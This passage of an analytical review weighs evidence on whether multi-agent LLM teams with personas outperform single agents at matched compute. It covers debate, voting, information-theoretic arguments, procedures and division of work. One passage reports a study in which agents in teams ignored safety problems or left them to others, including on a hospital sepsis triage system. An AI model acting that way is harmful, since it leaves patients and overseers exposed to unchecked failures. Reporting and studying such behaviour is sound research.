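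Suzgun and Kalai provide the most useful outside check of Solo Performance Prompting, which they ran with GPT-4 on eight tasks chosen for their own study. It averaged 57.7%, against 54.8% for a plain prompt and 59.1% for a prompt that only added "Let's think step by step". Its largest gain over the plain prompt was on the Game of 24, where it solved 25% of the puzzles against 3%. The method's first worked example is the same kind of puzzle, so if the study's prompt kept that example, it gave the model a full solution to a similar problem. Over the other seven tasks, the averages are 62.4% for Solo Performance Prompting, 62.2% for the plain prompt and 66.0% for step-by-step reasoning. Solo Performance Prompting did better than both on multi-step arithmetic, and much worse on finding checkmate in one move (17.2% against 36.4% for the plain prompt).

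Suzgun and Kalai's method averaged 61.4% without tools. Most of its lead came from the chess task, where it scored 57.2%. Typically, one expert call proposed a move and a second call, with a fresh context, checked it. This supports the argument about fresh eyes, but the checker had a different job and saw less of the history, so the result is weak evidence on whether it also needed the "Expert Chess Analyst" persona.

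### Different roles against identical ones

A fairer test of the argument about repetition is to change only the role prompts and keep the number of agents and rounds of discussion fixed. Both teams then make the same number of calls, so extra calls can't explain a difference between them.

Chan and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. Their ChatGPT agents read two chatbot answers to each of 80 open-ended questions and decided which was better or whether they were equal. The score is how often the decision matched the majority of three human annotators, who individually scored 71.7% on average. A single agent scored 53.8%, as did two agents with the same prompt speaking in turn for two rounds. Two agents with different roles scored 60.0%.

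Those scores correspond to 43, 43 and 48 questions, so the evidence for diverse roles here is a difference of five verdicts. The benefit also depended on how the agents talked. With three different roles and all agents speaking at once, the panel scored 55.0%, one question better than the single agent. With GPT-4, the panel with different roles beat a single agent by two questions.

The two sets of prompts also differed in instructions, not only in identity. Each identical agent was simply "an Annotator", while several of the distinct roles came with duties. The Critic, for example, had to check for clear sentences and good wording, question the other referees' judgements and propose an alternative if the two answers were tied. Two identical critics with those instructions might have done just as well.

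Chan and colleagues concluded that diverse role prompts are essential, and others have repeated the claim without giving the sample size. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of automated evaluation, lists the claim as an important finding. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reuses three of the personas in a reassessment of debate methods. The prompt for one of them, "General Public", describes someone "looking for updates on the investigation" even when the task is to answer a general question.

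Gu and colleagues report a much larger effect. They tested teams of two to five agents on 100 problems from the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a benchmark of high-school and competition mathematics. Every agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, and each team held two to five rounds of dialogue. Averaged over the number of rounds, the accuracy of specialist teams rose from 32.5% with two agents to 53.5% with five, while the accuracy of teams of identical mathematics experts fell from 34.5% to 31.5%.

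The fall is three problems out of 100, too few to distinguish from no change. The rise is 21 problems, which is hard to explain by chance. When both teams had five agents and the same number of dialogue rounds, the specialists led the identical agents by 22 points. This is the best evidence in this group that extra calls help only when the agents differ.

Again, the specialists' prompts contained more than a name. The identical agents got a single line saying that they were math experts. The specialists had separate jobs:

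- finding errors
- building proofs and reasoning step by step
- reading the problem and extracting the key information
- calculating
- checking the final answer

If agents joined the team in this order, a team of two had no one assigned to calculate, and each new member added a missing step of the solution as well as a new perspective. This could explain why two specialists did no better than two identical experts. Testing whether the division of labour matters would require giving every agent in the identical team the full list of jobs.

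The identical team was also a weak baseline. On the full set of level-five problems, Qwen2.5-72B alone solved 48.3% with chain of thought, far more than the identical experts averaged. The 100 sampled problems may be harder than the rest, since multi-agent debate solved 52.1% of the full set and at most 49% of the sample. Even allowing for that, this framework with generic roles seems to make the model worse, and some of the specialists' gain may only be recovery from that loss. Five specialists averaged about five points above the single model's 48.3%, and each of their answers took at least ten turns of dialogue rather than one response.

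Gu and colleagues also found tasks where their full system, which splits a question into subtasks and assigns roles, did worse than a single model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 70.3% with Qwen2.5-72B, against 73.7% for a plain prompt. They suggest that agents who discuss an obvious answer can talk one another out of it. So even supporters of differentiated roles limit their case to problems hard enough to need discussion.

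### Specialists for strong models

Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) claim in *PublicAgent* that specialisation has value "independent of model strength". That would mean roles do more than compensate for a model's weaknesses, because better models should need such compensation less. Their system answers questions from the public, such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults, with reports based on open government data. One agent clarifies the question, one finds a dataset, one writes and runs code to analyse it, and one writes the report, while a coordinator passes work between them.

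One study tested five models on 50 questions. Each test removed one agent, left its job to the coordinator, and compared the resulting report with the full system's. Another language model judged the reports on factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence, without being told which was which. With GPT OSS 120B, the highest-scoring model, the full system won 97.5% of the comparisons on average.

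The second-highest-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, benefited much less from the specialists. Its full system won between 53% and 84% of comparisons, depending on the agent and the criterion, where 50% would mean the agent made no difference. The scores that rank the models also appear to come from the full system. If so, the ranking partly reflects how well each model works with these agents, and it can't show how much a strong model would gain from them.

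The judging favoured the full system in another way. The instruction for completeness asked which report better covered "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions", which is nearly a list of the system's own agents. A report from a system without the intent agent would tend to lose on that criterion even if its answer was right. The judge did not compare the reports with known correct answers, and a report was factually consistent if it did not contradict itself or its own data. Even on that measure, the analysis agent did not help GPT-4o mini, since the full system won only 42% of the comparisons. Montazeri and colleagues read this figure as a sign that the model depends on the agent for factual accuracy, but a win rate below 50% means the judge more often preferred the reports written without the agent.

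The agents also had different tools. Only the analysis agent used the code execution environment, and the discovery agent searched the data repositories. Removing either agent often left the system with no meaningful output, which suggests that the tests may have removed capabilities along with roles. No test changed only the wording of the roles while keeping the tools and the order of work the same.

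Montazeri and colleagues conclude that their agents help by managing a long workflow, a much narrower benefit than the synergy between minds that Wang and colleagues describe. They argue that if the agents improved the reasoning, hard questions should have gained the most, but the full system's win rate hardly changed with the difficulty of the question (it stayed between 86% and 92% against a version without the analysis agent).

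## The case that extra computation explains the gains

Much of the evidence for role-playing teams compares a team with one model that answers once. This favours the team even if its roles have no effect. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, and in the later rounds they also read one another's work. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote over nine independent answers from one model, which can raise accuracy without any roles.

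People who make this argument accept that teams often beat a single answer. But they argue that a team's score is evidence that collaboration helps only if one model with the same computation budget can't match it.

### Early critiques of debate

Within a year of multi-agent debate's appearance, Smit and colleagues (2023) compared it with single-model prompting and with repeated independent sampling. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) lists their study among several in which debate did not reliably beat either method.

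*Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a single agent with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method across many reasoning tasks. Discussion outperformed the single agent only when the prompt contained no worked example. The chain-of-thought baseline for Solo Performance Prompting also lacked a worked example.

Choi and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises. If the agents are alike and all hear one another equally, their beliefs form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its current value. Suppose each of three agents has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. A round of debate may bring them into agreement, but each will still be right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote over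 their first answers would be right about 65% of the time. Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result by modelling debate as Bayesian inference. In their model, the agents converge on the truth if at least one of them starts with a correct answer.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the broadest matched test of debate. The test covered 23 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 problems from each of four automatically scored tasks. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

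| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer wherever the models had room to improve, but it never clearly beat voting. Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, though debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because the agents kept rereading each other's output. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

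The personas lowered debate's score on every task. For each model, Ferreira and colleagues had picked the three most dissimilar personas from a set of fifty deliberately eccentric ones, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Because these personas were styles of reasoning rather than jobs, the result is weak evidence about a team that pairs a solver with a checker.

The transcripts don't fit the martingale model exactly. Debaters changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and did the reverse in 4.0%, so debate corrected more errors than it introduced. But nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange, and voting over the same number of answers worked at least as well.

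Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. The transcripts had exceeded the context limits of five models, which then returned empty answers that were counted as wrong. Debate trailed sampling by 1.84 points in the original runs. After they reran the affected cases with higher limits, the gap was 0.06 points.

Other comparisons give more mixed results. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams of ten identical small models debated for three rounds, using 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents that revised their own answers alone, with equal or lower accuracy. But Qian also cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) that compared debate and voting at equal budgets and found that debate did better at some budget sizes and voting at others.

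### The information argument

Tran and Kiela extend the argument from debate to teams in general and support it with a proof. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see (the question and the agent's reasoning so far), and $M$ the messages agents in a team pass on. The proof has three steps.

1. The messages come from the context, so $M = g(C)$, where $g$ may involve chance. Nothing about the answer can get into $M$ except through $C$.
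2. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising or rewriting a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any.
3. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any decision rule could reach by looking only at $X$. Whatever rule the last agent applies to $M$, a reader of $C$ could copy it by generating $M$ from $C$ and applying the same rule. So $P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$.

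The mathematics is correct, and it describes a real risk. A worker that hands over a two-line summary may leave out a detail the next worker needs. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that illustrates this risk. Four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, though Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

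However, the proof applies only to an ideal reader, whose error rate is $P_e$. A large number determines its prime factors, so a list of them adds no information, but the list still helps a reader with limited time. The same inequality would also imply that chain-of-thought prompting is useless, since a model computes its reasoning steps from the question. Those steps help because a real model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, and a team's messages might help for the same reason.

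The proof also doesn't include the token budget, so it can't show whether one chain of 6,000 tokens beats three chains of 2,000, which is what a matched comparison measures.

The first step also describes most teams poorly. Each worker reasons from the question itself instead of condensing a single agent's reasoning, and one of them may find a correct step that the single agent would have missed. In majority voting, for example, every sample comes from the same question, so the samples add no information in the formal sense, yet the vote is often more accurate than any one of them.

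Agents that work independently can also waste computation by repeating each other. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* reports that on open-ended tasks a single agent produced more varied ideas than a team with the same prompts. The paper attributes this to the single agent being able to see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them.

Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models use context imperfectly. They write $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ for the part of the context that a model effectively uses when its reading is degraded by $\alpha$. The inequality ranks $C$ above $M$ but doesn't determine how $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ compares with $M$. They therefore predict that a single agent will outperform a team when it uses its context well, and that the team may catch up as the single agent's use of context gets worse.

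### Five teams against one agent

Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and answering each question requires linking several facts, such as who founded a company and where that person was born. Tran and Kiela used only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The prompts included no documents, so the models had to answer from memory.

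A single agent got the whole thinking budget in one call. A second version, "longer thinking", also had to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. The five teams split the budget among their workers:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner looks for independent subtasks, and workers do them at the same time.
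- Parallel roles: a Solver and a Second Solver each try to answer the question, alongside the Fact Extractor and the Skeptic. Each gets a quarter of the budget, and an aggregator combines their work.
- Debate: two agents answer separately and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer.
- Ensemble: several workers with the same instructions answer independently, and a judge picks the best answer.

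The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Single, longer thinking | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
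| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The plain single agent has the highest average from 500 tokens upwards. Its lead over parallel roles is 2.5 points at 500 tokens, 3.7 at 1,000 and 0.3 at 10,000.

At 100 tokens the order reverses, and most of the teams do much better than the single agent. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because so small a budget produces no useful reasoning. Part of the reversal comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does not keep strictly to the budget. On FRAMES, Google's interface reported 84 thinking tokens for the single agent, which scored 36.8%, and 343 for the four roles, which scored 60.9%. With the other three models, both the single agent and the role team used close to 100 tokens, and the role team still scored about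 four points higher.

I suspect that the uncounted text explains much of the rest.

The budget covers only thinking tokens, but the role prompts also have each worker write out an analysis, where it can keep reasoning without using the budget. The single agent's prompt tells it to be succinct and return only the final answer. This difference would favour the role team at every budget, but most when the budget is close to zero.

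At the highest budgets in the table, equal budgets don't mean equal token use, because each budget is a ceiling that a model needn't reach. With a ceiling of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 as a single agent and 4,850 as a team of four roles. It scored 26.3% alone and 27.1% as a team. So the team nearly closed the gap in the averages while using several times as many tokens, which fits the view that computation drives the gains. Token use was closer at a ceiling of 1,000. On MuSiQue, Qwen3 used 916 tokens alone and 1,000 as a team, and the single agent scored 26.0% to the team's 22.0%.

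Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is the one notable exception. Debate beat the plain single agent at every budget, by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela's summary, that a single agent is best or statistically tied at all but the smallest budget, holds there only because the longer-thinking version scored 45.5%. At 10,000 tokens, debate's reported confidence interval lies above those of both single agents, but it doesn't contain debate's own score, so the intervals need some caution. By Google's count, debate at that budget also used about three times as many thinking tokens as the longer-thinking agent and more than four times as many as the plain one.

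The prompts may also have limited the debaters. They require each debater and critic to output only an answer, so the judge chooses between two answers without reading any argument for them. A designer of debate systems could fairly object that this removes most of the debate.

The most relevant comparison for the effect of roles is between parallel roles and the ensemble, whose workers all have the same instructions. Parallel roles led by 5.5 points at 500 tokens and by 0.3 at 10,000. This suggests that giving workers different jobs helps when each has few tokens for reasoning, and stops helping when each has enough to solve the whole question. But the roles may not have caused the lead, because the role team's aggregator could combine several analyses, while the ensemble's judge had to pick one of the candidate answers.

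Tran and Kiela also removed the ceiling and compared the single agent with the sequential team across five Gemini models on MuSiQue. The team never scored higher than the single agent, but it nearly matched it with the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (48.9% against 49.1%). With Gemini 2 Flash, the team scored 30.8% and the single agent 34.7%.

The single agent and the sequential team often succeeded on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, both answered 265 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, while only the single agent answered another 124 correctly and only the team another 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's, which sometimes led it to the answer but more often led it away from the question.

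### When the single agent's reasoning is damaged

To test their prediction about degraded context, Tran and Kiela had Qwen3 write out its reasoning on MuSiQue questions, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Before the model answered, they damaged this text by deleting words, masking them, replacing them with random ones, or inserting irrelevant sentences. The table compares the scores under the heaviest damage of each kind with the scores for undamaged text.

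| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% replaced with random words | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team took a clear lead only when masking or random words had corrupted most of the text. With half the words deleted, it led by just 0.3 points. The team's own score hardly changed, plausibly because its workers pass written results to each other and the damage affected only their private reasoning.

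This supports the prediction, but by a margin of one to three points on one model. It is also an odd proxy for the problem agent builders worry about, where a long task fills the context with search results and old messages. The irrelevant sentences come closest to that problem, and the single agent stayed ahead when they were used.

### Matching calls and cost

*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026), as described in *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), compared an evolved team of planner, executor and critic with an evolved single agent, holding the total number of model calls fixed. The team did no better than the single agent, which was not an untuned baseline because it had been evolved too. Equal calls don't guarantee equal tokens, though, because a critic's call has to include the work under review.

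*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six team workflows with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tools, on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use. At most one of the six beat the single agent on average. The other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points and cost more. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* tested six frameworks that design their teams automatically, on tasks including software repair, web research and hard exam questions. The teams often cost about ten times as much as majority voting over chains of thought, for negligible gains.

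The strength of the model seems to matter too. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Tran and Kiela cite earlier work by the same group, which found that teams helped mainly with weaker models and in harder settings, and that the benefits shrank or reversed as models improved.

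### The reply from people who build teams

Some builders agree that their systems perform better because they use more tokens. *多代理（multi-agent）分工* (jimichanga, 2026), a Chinese-language article on dividing work among agents, describes Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system. A lead agent splits a question into parts and gives each to a subagent, which searches on its own and sends back its conclusions. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone.

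Anthropic's teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its single agents about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. These are a company's measurements of its own product, and the 90.2% figure doesn't come from a comparison at matched token budgets. But Anthropic argues that matching budgets misses the point, because a single agent's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, fills up before it can use that many tokens. Five subagents have five windows, and the pages they read stay out of the lead agent's window. Under the data processing inequality, the short report that a subagent sends back counts as a loss of information, but Anthropic regards this compression as the purpose of the design.

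Token counts also don't measure how long a method takes. If a question needs ten separate searches, ten agents can run them at once and finish in roughly the time of the slowest search, plus the time to merge the results. This works only when the parts of the task are independent. Debate was slower than voting in Ferreira and colleagues' tests because each round has to end before the next can start.

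Tokens also differ in price. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that, on tool-heavy tasks, an organised group of small models outperformed much larger models working alone. Small models' tokens usually cost less, so a team of them can use more tokens and still be cheaper. But in coding tests by Vals AI (*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?*, 2026), teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents.

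These are good reasons to use several agents, and they mean the matched-budget argument applies only to tasks that fit comfortably in one context. But they don't justify giving the agents personas. A lead agent could hand ten searches to ten subagents with the same generic prompt, and the searches would still run in parallel, each in its own context window.

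## The case that a role helps only when it carries a procedure, information or authority

The third view is that a role helps only when it gives an agent something its teammates lack, such as a procedure, information or authority. A lead agent can do this without personas by giving each of ten subagents its own search. Telling an agent that it is a historian does little, but it may help to tell it to date every document before drawing conclusions, to give it an archive that no other agent can search, or to let it block an answer that contradicts the sources.

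If this is right, removing only the job title from a useful role should barely change the score, while removing everything except the title should eliminate most of the gain.

### Written procedures

MetaGPT is the best-known early system built on this idea. Hong and colleagues (2023) borrowed from companies' standard operating procedures, which set out the steps of a job and the documents it must produce. They worried that if agents simply chatted, they would waste words and build on one another's mistakes.

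Each document has a set format. The product manager writes requirements under fixed headings, the architect's design lists files and interfaces, and a project manager splits that list into tasks for the engineers. The agents post these documents to a shared pool, and each agent reads only the kinds it needs for its job. The engineer can also run its code and use the error messages to fix it.

A MetaGPT architect has a title, a method, a document to produce and a restricted view of the project. Hong and colleagues tested teams with fewer roles, but removing the architect also removes the design document, so those tests can't separate the effect of the title from the effect of the procedure.

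### A title against a method

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) did separate them, though with one agent rather than a team. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and had to write a program that prepares a dataset and trains a model to make predictions from it. The experimenters ran the program and scored its predictions. They used five datasets, including one from Yelp where the task is to predict a star rating.

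The agent worked under one of five job titles: none, data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. With each title, it got one of four kinds of help:

- nothing more
- a request to write its own plan first
- an expert procedure, meaning written instructions on how to carry out a data-science job
- a tool that reports the type of each column, how many distinct values it has and how much data is missing, without advice on what to do next

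The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets where the task is to sort cases into classes. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's picks that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 100. Where the four job titles gave different scores, the table shows the range.

| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
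| No title, no help | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Title only | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Title and its own plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Procedure, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Procedure and title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Data tool and title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

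Titles alone had no effect. The "engineer" matched the agent without a title on every reported figure, so the model probably wrote the same program both times. The procedure raised F1 above 94 on Yelp and Volkert even when the agent had no title. The papers on generated profiles did not test a procedure without a title. Adding a title to the procedure gained four points on Yelp, two to four on EU-IT and nothing elsewhere.

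The data tool helped on WiFi and hurt on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues explain that a tool helps an agent that lacks information, but an agent that lacks a method needs a procedure. On the fifth dataset, where the task is to predict a number, almost nothing changed the error.

Some of these figures look doubtful. Predicting every star rating correctly is hard to believe, and a common cause of a perfect score is that the program had access to the answers, for instance by testing its model on its training data. The WiFi scores also seem to mix two measures. F1 for a single class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With only a role title, the reported precision of 40.2 and recall of 45.0 would give an F1 of 42.5, but the reported F1 is 37.3, which can happen when a program averages the scores over both classes. With the procedure, the figures fit a single class exactly (nine of ten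 true cases found, among 17 picks). If the measures do differ, part of the rise in F1 from 37 to 67 comes from the change of measure.

Orogat and colleagues also ran each setting only once, with a model that was far from the strongest. A stronger model may already know the procedure. They have some evidence on this from a separate test, in which models wrote a plan before answering mathematics and common-sense questions. Writing a free-form plan raised the score of a weak model, Qwen-7B, from 13.0% to 28.7% on school mathematics. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from planning, and the planning step built into CrewAI, a popular framework for agent teams, made them 2.5 to 15 times slower. The models wrote these plans themselves, though, and an expert's procedure could still contain something a strong model would not think of.

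The test covers writing data-science code. Titles might do more where the task is to recall facts.

### Choosing a role, or seeing the work

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared teams whose coordinator assigned the roles with teams whose members chose their own. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter network security system. The table shows the four main arrangements and their scores in a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents.

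| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it starts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone else | Its assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent for itself | The finished work of the agents before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent for itself | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent for itself | The roles that agents took on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

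Dochkina repeated the comparison between the Sequential and Coordinator teams with 16 agents and stronger models, on 120 tasks per model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Sequential team scored 0.875 and the Coordinator team 0.767. The gaps were similar for DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.4 graded each solution from one to four on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is the total divided by 16. Claude's gap is therefore 1.7 points out of 16.

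Dochkina concludes that designers should stop assigning roles and instead give agents a mission, a way of coordinating and a capable model. But the two teams differed in more than who chose the roles. Each agent in the Sequential team read what its predecessors had written for the same task and could fill the gaps, while agents in the Coordinator team worked at the same time and couldn't build on each other's text.

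The pilot suggests that seeing finished work mattered more than choosing a role. Agents also chose their own roles in the Broadcast and Shared teams, and both did worse than the team with a coordinator. Dochkina similarly attributes the Sequential team's lead to finished work being better information than intentions, old records or one agent's plan. That explanation fits the results better than the advice to drop roles.

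The direct test of free against fixed roles used teams of eight and found much smaller effects. Letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 (3.5%, or about a third of a point out of 16) and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519 (9.6%). GLM-5 had scored 12.2% higher under the Sequential arrangement than under the Coordinator one. Since it did worse when it picked its own role, that gain probably came from something other than role choice, though the comparison is rough because the team sizes differed.

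Dochkina treats GLM-5's loss as evidence that models below some threshold need structure. Claude agents declined to take part in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5 agents in 0.8%, which she interprets as a difference in how well the models judge their own competence. Two models are too few to locate a threshold, and the Claude gain is small enough that it might disappear in repeated runs.

The grades also call for caution because the tasks had no known answers to check against, and Dochkina acknowledges that a model acting as judge may favour longer responses. A solution that 16 agents have extended in turn may well be longer. The smallest team had four agents, so the experiment can't show whether any of these teams beat a single agent. The scores of GPT-4.1-mini teams hardly changed between eight and 64 agents, or between 64 and 256, and in the largest teams about 45% of the agents sat out.

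### Private information and authority

Dividing information among agents can make a task harder. In the experiment with private facts in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), most groups did far worse than one agent that had all the facts. As in studies of human groups, discussion tended to settle on what everyone already knew, and members either did not offer their private facts or did not press them once a consensus had formed. So giving an agent its own information is useful mainly when one agent could not have collected or held all of it.

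The information also has to reach whoever needs it. Orogat and colleagues placed up to 100 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours, and asked them to agree on a single value. Only groups in which every agent could message every other succeeded consistently, and they needed three rounds at every size. The sparser networks cost more and usually failed. Since the prompts and model stayed fixed, the difference came from who could talk to whom.

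Evidence on authority is thinner. Anthropic had swarms of agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, under three kinds of prompt. One told the agents to form teams, another assigned them to set teams (programming, artistic direction, play testing), and the last made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts "did not make much difference". But every game was bad, with a confusing interface and a pace that people could not play at, so the test could not have detected a modest benefit from hierarchy. The choice of model made a clearer difference. Among the five tested, only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on one another's files and got most of their changes accepted into the shared code.

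Authority over one specific matter may do more than a general title. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model. The tasks were ten consulting proposals and two software projects, one of them a system to help hospitals prioritise patients with suspected sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety failures in the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but getting agents to criticise one another's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help.

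The first remedy is a role with a duty attached, and the second is a document. Both worked, so the team may have needed a clear statement of what to check more than it needed someone in charge. Jones measured safe behaviour rather than correct answers, so the finding applies to reasoning only by analogy. The analogy is plausible, because five reviewers could all miss the same arithmetic mistake if each assumes that another has checked. A right of approval, such as a reviewer's power to block code, gives more authority than either remedy.

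### Dividing the work

The simplest role is an assigned piece of a larger job, since it needs no persona, special tool or method. Whether it helps depends first on whether the job can be divided. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) borrows a rule for this from distributed computing, in which engineers spread work over many machines.

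The rule, Amdahl's law, gives the greatest possible speedup $S$ from $n$ workers when a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{n}}$$

By Amdahl's law, five agents can do a job that is 90% parallel at most 3.6 times as fast as one agent. The limit is 1.7 times for a job that is half parallel and 1.2 times for one that is 20% parallel. The law leaves out the time agents spend communicating, so real teams should fall short of these limits.

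Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of one to five agents on programming jobs with 20 subtasks each. Each team ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The most parallel jobs had 18 subtasks that were independent of one another, while the most serial had 16 that depended on others. Teams with assigned subtasks sped up most on parallel jobs and hardly at all on serial ones, as the law predicts. On serial jobs they used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on average and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

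The experiment varied who handed out the work, and no agent had a persona. When the agents claimed subtasks for themselves, the results were worse:

| Median result | Subtasks assigned in advance | Subtasks claimed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the run | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

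The self-organising agents overwrote one another's files, started on functions before the code those functions depended on existed, and spent whole rounds sending messages without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

Assigned work seems to matter when agents can't see what the others are doing, which may explain why this result differs from Dochkina's, where self-organising agents won. Dochkina's winning teams worked one after another and could read everything already done. Mieczkowski's agents worked at the same time on files that kept changing, and they did badly without assignments, much like Dochkina's Broadcast and Shared teams. The studies also differ in that Mieczkowski and colleagues measured time and failed tests on code, while Dochkina used a model's grades for written plans.

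Vals AI tested a looser division of work on larger projects. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 complete web applications from written specifications, once as a single agent and once as a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. In the teams, a lead agent could give parts of the work to up to five subagents at a time. Automated browser tests checked each finished application, and its score is the share of tests it passed.

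| Model and effort | Score, single agent | Score, team | Cost per app, single agent | Cost per app, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
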